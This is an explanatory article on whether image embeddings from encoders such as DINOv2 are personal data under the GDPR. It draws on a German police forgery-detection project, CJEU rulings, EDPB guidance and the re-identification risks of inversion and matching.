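# Whether image embeddings are personal data under the GDPR, and whether pictures can be rebuilt from them

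## What an image embedding is and why keeping one raises a legal question

An image embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from a picture, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Engineers use embeddings to search picture collections, find near-duplicates and sort images into categories. Papers also call them feature vectors, descriptors or representations. Many collections, such as identity documents and hospital archives, include pictures of people, and their owners sometimes have to anonymise or delete the pictures. The owners may want to keep the embeddings, because people can't read them and they still work without the pictures. Whether the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, still applies to the embeddings is unsettled. The answer depends on the factual question of whether anyone can match the numbers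 to a person or rebuild the picture from them, and the legal question of how hard that must be before the GDPR stops applying.

### From a picture to a list of numbers

A digital picture is a table of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values. Comparing two pictures value by value works badly, because shifting a scan slightly to the left changes much of the table even though the document is the same. A good encoder replaces the table with a list of numbers that changes little under such shifts and a lot when the content changes.

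*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) introduced an encoder of the same name, which Meta released for anyone to use. DINOv2 cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide, converts each square into a list of numbers, and passes all the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list using information from the others. An extra list, the class token, goes through the same layers but belongs to no square, and by the end it summarises the whole picture.

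Training uses no captions or labels. Two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same picture, and training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop predicts the teacher's output for the other. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. A second task hides some squares of the picture from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those squares. After training on 142 million pictures, the encoder produces similar lists of numbers for pictures with similar content.

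For a 224-pixel picture, DINOv2 produces one global embedding, from the class token, and 256 patch embeddings, one for each square of the picture. In the largest version, each embedding has 1,536 numbers. The global embedding has about a hundredth as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. The patch embeddings have 393,216 numbers in total, more than two and a half times as many as the picture. These counts are a crude guide to how much information is kept, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, but they suggest that an organisation storing only global embeddings is in a different position from one that also keeps patch embeddings. The difference matters for inversion, which means rebuilding a picture, or something close to it, from its embedding.

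Some search systems fall in between. The retrieval method in *Region-Aware CLS Token Augmentation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (2026) uses ten lists of numbers per picture to balance overall context against local detail. Some represent the whole picture and others average over small regions.

A patch embedding can also describe more than its own square. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), researchers noticed in 2023 that DINOv2 tends to use background patches for computations about the whole picture. They added four extra lists of numbers, called register tokens, to move those computations out of the patches. Deleting the patch embeddings that lie over a face may therefore not remove all information about it.

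A face embedding comes from an encoder, such as ArcFace, trained for the narrower task of telling people apart by their faces. The encoder should give close lists to photographs of the same person, even if the light, pose and haircut differ, and distant lists to photographs of different people. Biometric texts call the resulting list a template. DINOv2 was not trained for this task, and only testing can establish how much information about a particular person its embeddings contain.

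### How a search finds similar pictures

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. If each list of numbers is treated as an arrow starting from the same point, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If embeddings had only two numbers, a scanned passport might get (3, 4), a second passport of the same model (4, 3), and a bank transfer form (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine similarity of the two passports is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, and that of the first passport and the bank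 form is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, although the second arrow is twice as long. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A vector store is a database that holds embeddings and finds those nearest to a query. The user supplies a new picture, the encoder computes its embedding, and the store returns the entries with the highest cosine similarity. The search doesn't need the old pictures. With a few thousand entries, the store can compare the query with every one of them, but larger stores use faster, approximate methods. Oquab and colleagues used the Faiss software library to pick their training pictures out of 1.2 billion images from the web, typically taking the four nearest neighbours of each example picture. This took less than two days on 160 graphics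 processors. Their index sorted the embeddings into groups, so that each query searched only the most promising ones, and replaced each embedding with a short code that approximates it. These codes contain less detail than the original embeddings, so anyone assessing a store needs to know whether it keeps the full embeddings or only the codes.

Oquab and colleagues tested whether a search using image embeddings could find other photographs of the same landmark, rather than of similar buildings. On the harder set of Oxford landmarks, the best version of DINOv2 scored 54.0 out of 100 for ranking the right pictures first, against 19.7 for OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. The score is far from perfect, and the test covered buildings, not people. Still, an encoder that was not trained to recognise individual buildings can often single one out, which weakens the assumption that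 a general-purpose embedding records only what kind of thing a picture shows.

### The GDPR and its three categories of data

The GDPR applies to companies, public bodies and most others who process personal data, and merely storing data counts as processing. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal ground for processing, may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, must secure the data, and must be able to show that it meets these requirements. Purely private use is exempt.

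Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". The information does not have to be readable by a human. A staff photograph with a name under it is personal data. If the employer replaces the names with code numbers and locks the list of codes away in another department, the photographs become pseudonymised data, assuming nobody can recognise the faces, because someone can tie them to a person only with additional information kept separately. Pseudonymised data remain personal data, and the controller keeps its duties. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which either never related to an identified or identifiable person or have been altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, taking into account cost,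 time and available technology.

The GDPR has no middle category with lighter duties for nearly anonymous data, so its duties apply to an embedding either in full or not at all, depending on whether the embedding is personal data. An embedding has no name on it and no visible face, but it is computed from a particular picture of a particular person. Anyone who has another photograph of that person can run the same calculation on it and compare the results.

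### The DOKIQ case

DOKIQ, a German police research project on recognising forged documents with AI, shows the problem in practice. The State Criminal Police Office (Landeskriminalamt) of Baden-Württemberg announced it in the press release *Das Kriminaltechnische Institut des Landeskriminalamts Baden-Württemberg startet in Kooperation mit der Hochschule* (2020). The project received about €1.02 million, and Stuttgart Media University was a partner. The office hoped it would speed up checking and help to spot connections between forgeries and whole series of them. Spotting these connections depends on old cases, since an examiner can only notice that a forged licence resembles one from three years ago if something of the earlier one has been kept for comparison.

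*Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, describes what such a system does. Users upload scans of passports, birth certificates or driver's licences from anywhere in the world, and various AI models flag possible signs of forgery. These warnings are only indications, and human experts decide whether a document is forged.

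*Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) describes the search component, which the office uses. It runs on DINOv2 embeddings and lets investigators compare new and closed cases with previously closed ones. Before a closed case goes into the database, DOKIQ has to anonymise it by blanking out faces, text and other personal details on the scan.

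The tool for this, which also relies on embeddings, builds on *Anonymization of Documents for Law Enforcement with Machine Learning* (Eberhardinger, Takenaka and colleagues, 2025). For each new scan, the system finds the most similar document that an expert has already redacted by hand, then combines the expert's redactions with automatic detection of faces, text, barcodes and the machine-readable zone (the lines of coded characters on a passport). The team trained a DINOv2 encoder from scratch on 320,257 scans from the office. In a test on 54 document types, the most similar document was always of the right document model.

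Placing the black boxes was harder. On 206 scans that the team had marked up by hand, the overlap between the system's boxes and the correct ones averaged 0.741, where 1 would be perfect. Copying the expert's boxes unchanged scored 0.571, and automatic detection alone scored 0.486. The system did worst on signatures because it had no detector for them. A redacted scan may therefore still show part of a name or signature, and a controller who calls it anonymous has to check for that as well.

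Redaction also harms the search. An embedding of the redacted scan differs from an embedding of the original, so the search returns some different cases. Chen and colleagues discuss computing the embedding before redaction and storing it with the redacted picture. The search would then return the same results as before, as long as each picture stays linked to its embedding. They say it is unclear whether the law allows this, and they are concerned, given research on reversing embeddings, that someone could restore the personal details. For this they cite a 2015 paper by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi on inverting image representations. That paper is a reason to test whether the details can be restored, but it is eight years older than DINOv2, so it cannot show how much of a passport scan could be recovered from a DINOv2 embedding.

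Police work on crime falls under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016). Article 3(1) of that directive defines personal data in exactly the same words as the GDPR, so whether the embeddings are personal data depends on the same definition.

Chen and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture DINOv2 weights most heavily. On a scanned scientific paper, most of the weight fell on the white space and much less on the text, and they infer that the encoder relies largely on page layout. On a celebrity portrait, the weight was spread over the face, hair and background. If embeddings of documents mostly record layout, they might contain little about the holder. But the maps don't establish this, because they come from single examples and show where the last layer puts its weight rather than what someone could extract from the output.

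The office's own motive also counts against it. If blanking the faces and text made no difference to the embeddings, the search would work as well after redaction, and nobody would need the original embeddings. The change in results is some evidence that they depend on the parts the law requires the office to remove. It is not conclusive, because a black box is itself a new visual feature and could shift an embedding even if the original embedding contained no personal detail.

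Each embedding has to point to a case, the same link that makes the originals useful. If the office keeps a separate file under that case number that names the document's holder, the embedding looks pseudonymised whether or not anyone can turn it back into a picture.

The office, like any controller with a similar collection, has to apply the legal test before the technical ones, because the legal test determines whose abilities count and how much effort to assume they will make. The technical tests can then measure linkage, meaning whether someone can tell that an embedding and, say, a named photograph concern the same person, and inversion, meaning whether someone can rebuild a picture from its embedding. With those results the controller can decide whether its embeddings are personal data. It can then choose whether to keep the original embeddings under data protection law, compute new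 ones from the redacted pictures, or keep the originals in some protected form.

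## The GDPR test for whether an embedding is personal data

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable natural person, and anonymous otherwise. A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly", for example from a name, an identification number, location data, or factors specific to their physical, genetic, economic or social identity.

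The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on what EU law means, and national courts have to follow its interpretation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issues guidelines. These don't bind the courts, but they show how the authorities that impose fines are likely to read the law. The most relevant are the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which update an opinion from 2014. The EDPB adopted them for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so the final version may differ.

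### Whether the information relates to a person

The usual test comes from *Nowak*, a CJEU judgment of 20 December 2017: information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The case concerned an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers in a professional exam. The comments related to the candidate because they assessed the candidate's work, and to the examiner because they expressed the examiner's opinion. One record can therefore be the personal data of two people, just as a passport scan can concern both the holder and the official who signed it.

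Information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect is linked to them. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU corrected a lower court that had required all three to be examined together.

The EDPB gives a picture of a person as an example of information that relates to someone by its content. It adds that the link need not be obvious and may take further processing to reveal. An embedding of 1,536 unreadable numbers can therefore relate to a person if someone can work out from it that the person has a beard or wears a headscarf. A face embedding easily meets this condition because the encoder is designed to record what distinguishes one face from another. The case is less clear for the global embedding of a passport scan. If DINOv2 mostly records page layout, as Chen and colleagues suspect, the embedding might describe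 little more than the type of passport and a slight tilt in the scan.

Even then, the purpose of the data can link them to a person. Data about an object relate to a person if someone uses them, or is likely to use them, to evaluate or influence that person or treat them in a certain way. The EDPB's examples are the value of a house when it is used to set the owner's tax, and a car's service record when it is used to judge the mechanic. Embeddings in a police search system for forged documents also meet this test, because investigators compare them to find out whether two documents come from the same forger, and the answer affects how they treat the person who presented the document. Embeddings that a photo archive uses only to delete duplicate files have no such purpose.

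The EDPB illustrates effect with a taxi company that records its taxis' positions to plan better routes. The same records show when a driver takes a break. There has to be a concrete possibility that someone will treat the individual differently as a result. A shop that computes embeddings from camera frames to measure queues would be in the same position if its manager could also use them to see which cashier keeps leaving the till.

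The argument that an embedding does not relate to anyone will rarely succeed when the picture's subject is a person. It has a better chance when people appear in the picture by accident. If a passer-by takes up twenty pixels of a street photograph, the global embedding may be almost the same with or without them. A controller can check this by painting the passer-by out and computing the embedding again, but the result would apply only to that picture and could differ for patch embeddings.

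The EDPB points out that anonymous research data often still relate to the people studied. The data are anonymous because nobody can realistically tell who those people are. Most disputes over embeddings will likewise depend on whether the person is identifiable.

### Whether the person is identifiable

In the EDPB's reading, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. If a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog, the combination identifies that person. By the same reasoning, someone who can tell that a new photograph shows the same woman as entry 8,812 in a vector store has identified her, even without knowing who she is.

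Some collections of embeddings are personal data because of the information stored with them, whatever the embeddings themselves reveal. A vector store usually keeps a note beside each embedding, such as a file name, a date or a case number. If the file name contains a surname, the person is already identified. A case number that leads to a named file, as it might at the police office in Baden-Württemberg, makes the person identifiable to anyone who can open that file. Both remain true if the pictures are deleted.

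For embeddings with no such label, the test is in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles. The assessment must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, "either by the controller or by another person", taking into account cost, time, available technology and technological developments. According to the CJEU, a means of identification doesn't count if the risk appears in reality to be insignificant because identification is prohibited by law or impossible in practice, for instance because it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour.

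Computing power is rarely the obstacle to identifying someone from an embedding. Comparing one photograph with a million stored embeddings of 1,536 numbers each takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The person attempting it also needs access to the stored embeddings, the encoder that produced them and a photograph of the right person, and the comparison has to be accurate enough to distinguish that person from similar people. Anyone can download DINOv2, so a controller that uses the published version can't rely on the encoder being hard to obtain. Rebuilding a picture takes more skill than comparing embeddings, but the test is still what someone could realistically do with the data.

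### Whose abilities count

Recital 26 refers to the controller or "another person" but does not specify which other people matter. Four CJEU judgments bear on this question, none of them about pictures.

The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the earliest of these cases, concerned the internet addresses that German federal websites stored about their visitors. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed from time to time, and only the visitor's internet access provider knew which customer had used which address. The CJEU held that such an address is personal data for the website operator if the operator has legal means to identify the visitor with the provider's help, for example by going to the authorities after a cyberattack. Data can therefore be personal even when someone else holds the identifying information, as long as the holder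 of the data has a realistic and lawful way to obtain it.

A town archive that holds unlabelled embeddings and could lawfully request named photographs from the passport office would be in a similar position. But an internet address and a time lead to one customer account, while comparing embeddings produces a ranking of similar pictures. *Breyer* supports counting the passport office's photographs among the available means of identification, but only a test of the encoder can show whether the right person would rank first.

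The CJEU's *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023) concerns data that a company shares with others. A German association of vehicle parts wholesalers wanted automated access to the truck maker Scania's repair information, including a list of vehicle identification numbers. The CJEU accepted that such a number is not personal data in itself. But the vehicle's registration certificate shows it next to the holder's name and address, so it is personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it with a specific person. If the independent businesses that received the numbers had those means, which the German court had to determine, the numbers were also indirectly personal data for Scania, which made them available.

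A controller that shares embeddings therefore can't consider only its own ability to identify people. Suppose a museum has deleted its visitor photographs but kept their embeddings, and has no way to recognise anyone from them. If it gives the embeddings to a company that can match them to its large collection of named portraits, the embeddings are personal data for the company and, because of the transfer, for the museum as well.

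Publication further widens the circle of people whose ability to identify someone matters. In *OC v Commission*, decided on 7 March 2024, the EU's anti-fraud office OLAF had issued a press release about alleged fraud by a scientist it did not name. The scientist argued that she was easy to identify from it, as the law blog Inside Privacy reports in *European Court Clarifies Concept of Personal Data*, but the EU's General Court disagreed and dismissed her claim for damages. According to eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*, the CJEU found that this was an error of law and sent the case back. The question was whether readers could reasonably identify her from the press release, in particular by combining it with information on the internet. In the follow-up judgment, the CJEU's *OC v European Commission* (2025), the General Court ordered the Commission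 to pay her €50,000. The case also involved the presumption of innocence and the confidentiality of the investigation.

Because a press release is meant for investigative journalists, who have better research skills than an average person, the EDPB infers that the assessment had to include them. A research group that posts a file of embeddings for anyone to download should expect some users to have similar skills. These users may know which hospital or school the pictures came from, find staff or class photographs online, and run the same encoder on those photographs.

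### When data are personal for one party and anonymous for another

The CJEU addressed this most directly in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Banco Popular Español in 2017. It then invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a randomly generated 33-digit code in place of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to the people who had commented.

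Five people complained that nobody had told them about the transfer to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB. After the SRB asked for a review, the EDPS issued a revised decision in November 2020. The General Court annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The dispute fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, and the CJEU reads the two definitions alike.

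The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data, rejecting the EDPS's argument that the existence of identifying information somewhere is enough to make them so. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation can prevent everyone except the controller from identifying the person, and for those others the data are not personal. The comments would not be personal data for Deloitte only if it could neither undo the protective measures nor link the comments to the people who wrote them in other ways, such as by cross-checking them with other data. They remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key.

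The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, which required it to tell people about possible recipients when it collected their comments. For that duty, the CJEU assessed identifiability at the time of collection and from the SRB's position, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone later. The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the rest of the case back. A museum that plans to share embeddings with an outside company should therefore name the company, or the type of company, when it collects the photographs, even if it expects the embeddings to be anonymous for that company.

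Under the ruling, data that are anonymous for a recipient can still be personal when the recipient passes them on. If it cannot be ruled out that the next holder has reasonable means to identify the people concerned, the data are personal for both the transfer and the next holder's processing.

Controllers who want to treat embeddings as anonymous can use two arguments from the judgment. The CJEU said that the concept of personal data is broad but "not unlimited". It also said that some duties, such as informing the person, make sense only for a party that can identify that person. A laboratory that receives only unlabelled embeddings and has no related photographs can reasonably claim that it cannot identify anyone.

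Embeddings differ from the SRB's codes in a way that weakens the claim. A randomly generated code contains no information about the person, so it can't identify them without the key. An embedding can be matched to a person without a key, using the encoder and another photograph of them. Embeddings are designed for this kind of comparison, which the judgment calls cross-checking. It remains possible even after the key and the originals are deleted. The comments Deloitte received carried a similar risk, since a comment might have contained a personal detail that identified its author, but that depended on what each author happened to write.

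The same point affects the argument about duties, for example when a former patient asks the laboratory for access to their data. The laboratory may not know which embedding is theirs, but it can compute the embedding of a photograph the patient supplies and search for a match. If the search reliably finds the right entry, the laboratory can identify people whose photographs it can obtain. If the search returns a random selection of similar-looking patients, the laboratory's claim of anonymity is much stronger.

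### How the EDPB applies the judgments

The EDPB accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. Its assessment starts by identifying the relevant entities, typically the parties for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. An organisation that wants to keep embeddings for its own use has to assess whether they are anonymous in its own hands. If it plans to give them to independent recipients, it has to consider whether they are anonymous in the recipients' hands. Parties that have no access to the data and no realistic prospect of getting it need not be considered. The EDPB derives three technical criteria from this legal analysis and gives two ways of applying them, one that takes account of differences between the entities and a simpler one that ignores them.

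The likelihood of identification does not have to be zero, only insignificant in reality. Neither the CJEU's judgments nor the legal part of the guidelines gives a percentage for "insignificant". This matters for embeddings because tests produce percentages. A controller who finds that a comparison picks out the right person in 3 of 1,000 attempts still has to argue why that rate is or isn't insignificant, given who might try and how they could tell a correct match from a wrong one.

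The likelihood of identification also has to be insignificant for every person in a dataset. If a method protects most people but leaves some identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless the controller separates the two groups and handles each on its own. An average matching rate can hide such cases. For example, matching might fail for the embeddings of 50,000 ordinary portraits but succeed for those of a few people with unusual facial features.

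#### Companies that process data for someone else

A party that processes data on behalf of a controller has to judge from the controller's position whether the data is personal. The EDPB gives the example of an online retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. But if a hospital sends records without identifying details to an independent research institute that decides for itself how and why to use them, the institute judges from its own position whether they are personal data.

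On the EDPB's reading, a cloud company that hosts a hospital's vector store holds personal data whenever the hospital does, even if the company could never recognise a patient. The EDPB reasons that the GDPR is meant to stop controllers from escaping their duties by outsourcing. This reading is sensible, but the CJEU did not settle the point in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPS had argued that Deloitte was not a controller and worked under a contract with the SRB, but the court found no need to examine that argument. A hosting company could therefore still contest the EDPB's view in court.

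#### Help from others, and illegal means

A party's means of identifying people include what it can get others to do. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, so the technique counts as one of the partner's means. A recipient of embeddings therefore cannot rely on having no machine learning staff if a contractor could do the matching or rebuild the pictures at a reasonable price. The EDPB is also wary of the argument that nobody would bother to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident. The value of identifying someone and the risk to the person attempting it still matter, and are weighed against the effort.

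Depending on the circumstances, the people to consider may include rogue employees, friends and neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. Friends and neighbours seldom have access to the data, but they have plenty of photographs of the person, which someone with access could use to identify that person.

The CJEU excludes means that the law prohibits, but under the EDPB's approach a controller cannot always dismiss unauthorised face matching because it is illegal. The EDPB accepts the general assumption that people obey the law, but says that evidence of a concrete risk can rebut it, such as weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the penalties, poorly protected data, or earlier breaches in comparable situations. In the EDPB's example, a media company shares data with a local authority and keeps the original sources on its own servers. The data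 are anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law. But the company's network security is out of date and has been breached before, so criminals who intercepted the shared data could also steal the sources and combine them. The data are not anonymous for those criminals, and the company has to improve its security before testing again. The same reasoning would apply to an organisation that stores original photographs and supposedly anonymous embeddings on the same badly protected network.

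A contract, such as a licence that forbids users to re-identify people in a set of embeddings, doesn't count as a legal prohibition, even if it binds the users. It can support technical measures, but the parties may change or ignore it. The EDPB's caution about such contracts seems justified, especially for published files, because the publisher can hardly find out what thousands of unknown users do on their own computers.

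#### Changes over time

Anonymous data may become personal data again if better techniques or new sources of information make identification likely enough. The controller is then accountable for what it does with them. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment and notes that a security incident can also change the status of data if the assessment relied on something staying secret. For example, some organisations train their own encoder and don't publish it, which makes it harder for outsiders to compute matching embeddings. If the encoder leaks, the organisation loses that protection and has to check whether it must report a personal data breach.

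The GDPR applies until the data become anonymous. Computing an embedding from a photograph of an identifiable person is processing of personal data, and so is anonymising or deleting the photograph. The controller needs a legal ground for this processing, has to tell people about it, and should keep records of how it tested whether the result is anonymous.

### The IQVIA decision

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has already fined a company that relied on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that its data were anonymous. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports a €5 million fine against IQVIA Operations France on 26 May 2026. The company does studies for pharmaceutical firms using two databases that the CNIL had authorised. One receives data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other from several thousand doctors, and together they cover tens of millions of people. The CNIL fined the company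 for breaking the conditions of the authorisations and failing to inform patients, among other things. PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5m for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) traces the case to inspections in 2021, well before the CJEU's judgment.

The CNIL's sanctions committee found that the data were only pseudonymised, because the patients could be re-identified by reasonable means. Each patient had a unique identifier, so their treatment could be followed over time. Both databases recorded year of birth, sex, doctor and prescriptions, and the doctors' database also recorded diagnoses, weight, number of children and sick leave. These records could be combined with public information. The committee added that IQVIA had not disputed that it processed personal data until the CJEU's judgment came out, and had itself applied for the authorisations.

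The decision fits an earlier ruling by France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, on 13 February 2026 about other companies that processed data from doctors and pharmacies. According to Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization*, data that companies can re-identify in practice, even with some effort, are personal data for them unless the risk is insignificant.

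Neither case involved embeddings, and their facts were unfavourable to the companies. A collection with one unlabelled embedding per person lacks the long medical history that made IQVIA's patients recognisable. But embeddings can act as a persistent identifier even if nobody assigned one. If a collection contains embeddings of several pictures of the same person, and those embeddings are very similar, anyone can group them and follow that person through the collection, much as IQVIA could follow a patient by number. This is likely with face embeddings, because their encoders are trained to give pictures of the same person similar embeddings, and uncertain with general ones. Grouping the embeddings would also bring together any dates, places or diagnoses stored with them.

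### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, whether information is personal data for the party holding it would depend on that party's ability to identify the person, even if somebody else could do so. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *When data relate to us* that companies could then escape the GDPR by claiming they can't re-identify anyone.

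The proposal appears largely to write *EDPS v SRB* into law, since that judgment also allows data to be personal for one party and not for another. EDRi reads the judgment as requiring an assessment of what anyone could reasonably do with the information, which goes further than the CJEU, which expressly accepted that data may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned. EDRi's objection about passing data on is stronger. In *Scania* and *EDPS v SRB*, the abilities of later recipients could make data personal for the party that passed it on. A definition based only on the present holder's abilities would weaken this protection, and a museum could hand over embeddings without asking what the recipient could do with them.

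The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion, concerned about its effects on pseudonymised data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states had opposed it since February 2026. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

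The European Parliament had not settled its position when White reported on the Council's agreement on 22 October, and the final negotiations between the institutions can't start until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. On 19 November the French human rights league LDH published *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a joint appeal to EU legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

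Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a new text, controllers have to apply the existing definition as the CJEU interprets it. Relying on the Commission's version now would be risky, since the Council has already rejected it. If that version became law, it would mainly help organisations that hold embeddings but have neither the original pictures nor other photographs of the people in them. An organisation that keeps the originals, or a case number that leads to a name, could identify the people itself, so its embeddings would be personal data under either definition.

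## What authorities have said about stored embeddings, and when they are biometric data

The most direct official statement on stored embeddings concerns text. It comes from *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide published in 2026 by the Bavarian State Commissioner for Data Protection (BayLfD), who supervises public bodies in Bavaria. The guide is for public bodies that want to connect a language model to their own files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts the files into short passages, an encoder computes an embedding of each passage, and a vector store holds the embeddings. When a user asks a question, the store finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and adds them to the question, so the language model can draw on them.

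If the files contain personal data, the Commissioner considers the embeddings, as a rule, to be personal data too, because a similarity search lets someone draw conclusions about the underlying content. The words "as a rule" (*regelmäßig*) allow for exceptions, but the guide gives none. It also tells public bodies to prevent unauthorised access to the vector store and reconstruction of its contents.

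A similarity search can reveal content even to someone who has only the embeddings. For example, an intruder who has copied the embedding of a sentence from a personnel file can guess at the sentence, trying "Ms Weber was ill in March" and "Ms Weber was promoted in March", run both guesses through the same encoder, and see which result is closer to the copied embedding. By refining the guesses, the intruder can approach the original statement.

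Guessing also works for pictures, up to a point. Someone with the embedding of an unknown photograph can compare it with embeddings of pictures of weddings, hospital wards and passports to find out what kind of scene it shows. If the encoder is CLIP, they can also type their guesses as text, because CLIP learned from captioned images and gives a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. But a photograph, unlike a personnel file, usually doesn't contain names. Learning that a picture shows a bearded man in a hospital bed doesn't identify him unless the search can also distinguish him from other men who fit that description. The Commissioner's reason is therefore a good argument that a picture's embedding relates to the person shown, but a much weaker argument that the person is identifiable. Scanned documents are a mixed case because they show printed names, which the embedding may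 or may not record.

### The German authorities' joint guidance

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, also deals only with language models in its guidance on RAG, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The authorities assume that the vector store keeps each passage of text next to its embedding. Anyone who finds an entry can then read the passage, so they did not need to decide whether the embedding would be personal data on its own. They say that people have rights over the contents of the vector store "insofar as" it involves personal data, and they require a legal ground for running personal data through the encoder and storing the results.

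The authorities consider access to confidential information easier to control in a vector store than in a language model. An operator can restrict parts of the store to certain departments or staff, but can't control which users get information that a language model learned in training. The authorities accept that a RAG system with such restrictions may process even health data. They also warn of membership inference, an attack that establishes whether a particular record is in a collection. With picture embeddings, an attacker who has someone's photograph could look for an almost identical entry. A match in a clinic's vector store would suggest that the person had been a patient there.

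The authorities consider deletion straightforward because the operator can access each entry in the store directly and apply the usual retention periods. But to delete the right embedding when a picture's retention period ends, the controller has to know which entry belongs to which picture, and this link may identify the person. A controller who removes the links to make the embeddings more anonymous can then find an individual's entry only by searching with a photograph.

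The Datenschutzkonferenz also asks operators to check whether computing embeddings still serves the purpose for which they collected the data, since embeddings make a new kind of search possible. A school that took portraits for a yearbook would have to check this before making them searchable. The authorities add that nobody can trace why a passage receives a particular embedding or exactly what the numbers mean. They treat this as a transparency problem and don't suggest that it makes the embeddings anonymous.

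Authorities have given controllers little advice on embeddings of anything other than text. In 2025 the LfDI Baden-Württemberg, the data protection authority of the state whose police run DOKIQ, published the *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)*, an index of thirteen papers on AI from German, Austrian, French, British and EU bodies. It lists where each paper discusses personal data, deletion and other requirements. It has no heading for embeddings, though some of the papers may mention them in passing. No authority is known to have taken a position on embeddings from a general image encoder such as DINOv2.

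### The argument that an embedding is anonymous

A global embedding leaves out most of the picture, and training only pushes the encoder to keep details that help with the training task. Two strangers photographed against the same grey background may get almost the same embedding. If so, nobody could tell from the embedding which of them was in the picture, however hard they tried.

The holder may also lack everything needed for a comparison. A university that receives 10,000 unlabelled portrait embeddings, without the portraits, other photographs of the people or the name of the encoder, can measure how varied the collection is but can't tell who any of the embeddings shows. It could rely on *EDPS v SRB*, under which pseudonymised data need not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone.

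This is a strong argument for the university, but few holders are in its position. An organisation that searches its embeddings needs the encoder for every new query, so the argument mainly helps holders who want the embeddings for something else, such as statistics. Even they may be able to guess the encoder. Embeddings of 1,536 numbers could come from the largest version of DINOv2, and anyone who has one picture from the collection can test this guess by computing its embedding and looking for an exact match.

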